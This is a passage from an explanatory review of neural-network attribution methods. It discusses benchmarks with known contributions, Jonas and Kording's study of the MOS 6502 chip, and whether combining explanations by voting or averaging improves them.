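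Clark and colleagues report that the methods usually scored about the same on a given problem and model. This fits the idea that the difficulty of the problem affects many methods at once, which would mean their errors aren't independent. But similar scores don't prove that the methods highlighted the same wrong pixels. The benchmark is also limited because the researchers tried only two designs of nonlinear network and, in the problem with moving shapes, had to make the shapes unusually easy to see before the networks could learn it.

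### Functions with known contributions

Climate researchers took a more mathematical route. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) generates outcomes from functions that add up a separate contribution from each input, so the right score for an input is simply its contribution. Take the invented function

F = x₁² + 3x₂

For an input of (2, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the contributions are 4 and 3. If a network has learned the function perfectly, integrated gradients, Shapley values and single-input removal all give these numbers. Gradient times input gives 8 and 3, because the slope of x₁² at 2 is 4.

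This design can catch a method that gives wrong results for curved functions, but it can't distinguish between methods that disagree only when inputs interact. That is a serious gap, because inputs interact often in real networks. The design does avoid the disputes that usually arise over the right answer when inputs interact.

In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) extended the approach to networks that classify images. Their images contain circular and square frames, and pixels in a circle count towards one class while pixels in a square count against it, compared with a blank image. This tests whether a method gets the sign of a contribution right, which many benchmarks ignore. They point out that the network only approximates the function that generated the labels. An accurate description of the network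 can therefore differ slightly from the known answer, and the comparison is fair only if the network has learned the task very well.

### A microprocessor as a test case

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of brain research on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. Unlike a neural network, the chip was designed by engineers rather than trained on data. But it produces complicated behavior from 3,510 simple parts, its designers know how it works at every level, and researchers can record or change any part in a simulation.

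The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then, for example, sends two numbers to a unit that adds them. Small stores called registers hold the numbers in the meantime. A successful analysis would recover something like this description.

Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

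No transistor is dedicated to a single game. Transistors do simple jobs such as helping to add two digits, and a game may fail without a particular transistor because it needs that job done at a critical moment. The experiment correctly shows whether a particular game starts without a particular transistor, but it reveals little about the transistor's role, and the result may differ for a fourth game.

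Another analysis used an algorithm to sort the transistors into types by their connections, and the types formed neat patterns across the chip. Some types matched real differences in use, such as storing a value. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the classification didn't reveal how the processor works. Jonas and Kording also studied the activity of single transistors, the correlations between them and recordings of the whole device. They conclude that the methods found interesting structure without describing how the chip organises its work.

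This matters for agreement because several methods can all give real, orderly results and still miss what the researcher wants to know. The same need not happen with neural networks. Researchers can now choose inputs that isolate one task, and they can swap internal states between runs, which is more informative than removing parts. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation. But the chip has much less redundancy than a brain, so removing one part at a time should have been unusually effective.

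### Combining explanations

If methods make different mistakes, combining their results should give a better explanation than most of them give alone. Suppose the parts of an image are A, B and C, in order of their true importance. One simple way to combine rankings is the Borda count, which gives a part 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. Here are two sets of three methods:

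| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Points for A, B, C | Combined ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different errors | A, B, C | B, A, C | A, C, B | 5, 3, 1 | A, B, C |
| Shared error | A, B, C | B, A, C | B, A, C | 4, 5, 0 | B, A, C |

In both sets, one method is right and two are wrong. Combining the three gives the right answer when the two wrong methods make different errors, but does worse than the best method when they make the same ones.

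In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) studied when combining methods works in practice. They applied ten methods to networks that classify photographs and medical images, and used each method to rank small square patches of the image. They then combined the rankings by simple averaging or by one of four voting rules, including the Borda count. To judge a ranking, they covered the 20 highest-ranked patches and measured the network's remaining accuracy and how many of its predictions stayed the same, both of which should be low if the ranking is good.

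The voting rules have a theoretical justification if the methods' rankings scatter around one true ranking according to

P(ranking) ∝ exp(−γ × distance from the true ranking)

where a larger γ means less scatter. In other words, small errors have to be more common than large ones in a particular way. Xu and colleagues combined either all ten methods or only a selection that fitted this formula. Their results for one network design, ResNet-18, on photographs and on images of skin conditions were:

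| Ranking | Photographs: accuracy left | Photographs: predictions unchanged | Skin: accuracy left | Skin: predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Voting, all ten methods | 0.35–0.39 | 0.42–0.47 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.58–0.66 |
| Voting, selected methods | 0.30–0.32 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.48–0.49 | 0.54–0.57 |

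Combining all ten methods usually gave a result about as good as the best single method's, or worse. Combining selected methods gave a better result in three of the four columns. For photographs, no combination matched the best single method at changing the network's predictions, so the paper slightly overstates the result when it describes a "clear improvement". A combination that comes close to the best method may still be useful to someone who doesn't know which method that is.

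For the selection, Xu and colleagues measure distances from the combined ranking because nobody knows the true one. If most methods share an error, the combined ranking will share it too, and methods that make the error will look accurate.

They also tested whether independence matters by splitting the data into separate parts, training a network on each, and combining the explanations of the different networks. This made no meaningful difference compared with training all the networks on the same data. Splitting the data mainly removes errors that come from the particular examples in each part. Other errors remain, because random parts of one dataset contain the same misleading patterns and a flawed method has the same flaw when applied to every network. The result therefore doesn't show that shared errors are harmless.

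*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) weights the methods to maximise the quality of the combined explanation. It proves that this improves explanations, partly because giving one method all the weight is always an option, so the best combination can't do worse than the best single method on the chosen measure of quality. But the guarantee covers only that measure, and some measures, such as covering patches, give an explanation a higher score for highlighting suppressors.

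None of these studies measures how well agreement predicts correctness, and it seems no published study does. Thackshanaramana's proposed diagnostic score comes fairly close, but it predicts whether an explanation for a particular case will be stable, and a stable explanation can be wrong.

A researcher could run such a study with the existing images from XAI-TRIS. For every pair of methods, she could count how many of the pixels that both rank highly lie on a shape, then compare this with the figure for each method alone. The results would probably vary greatly between pairs. In the benchmark with the distractor, for example, shuffling and LRP agree on the upper right corner, but replacing either of them with the activation pattern would end that agreement.
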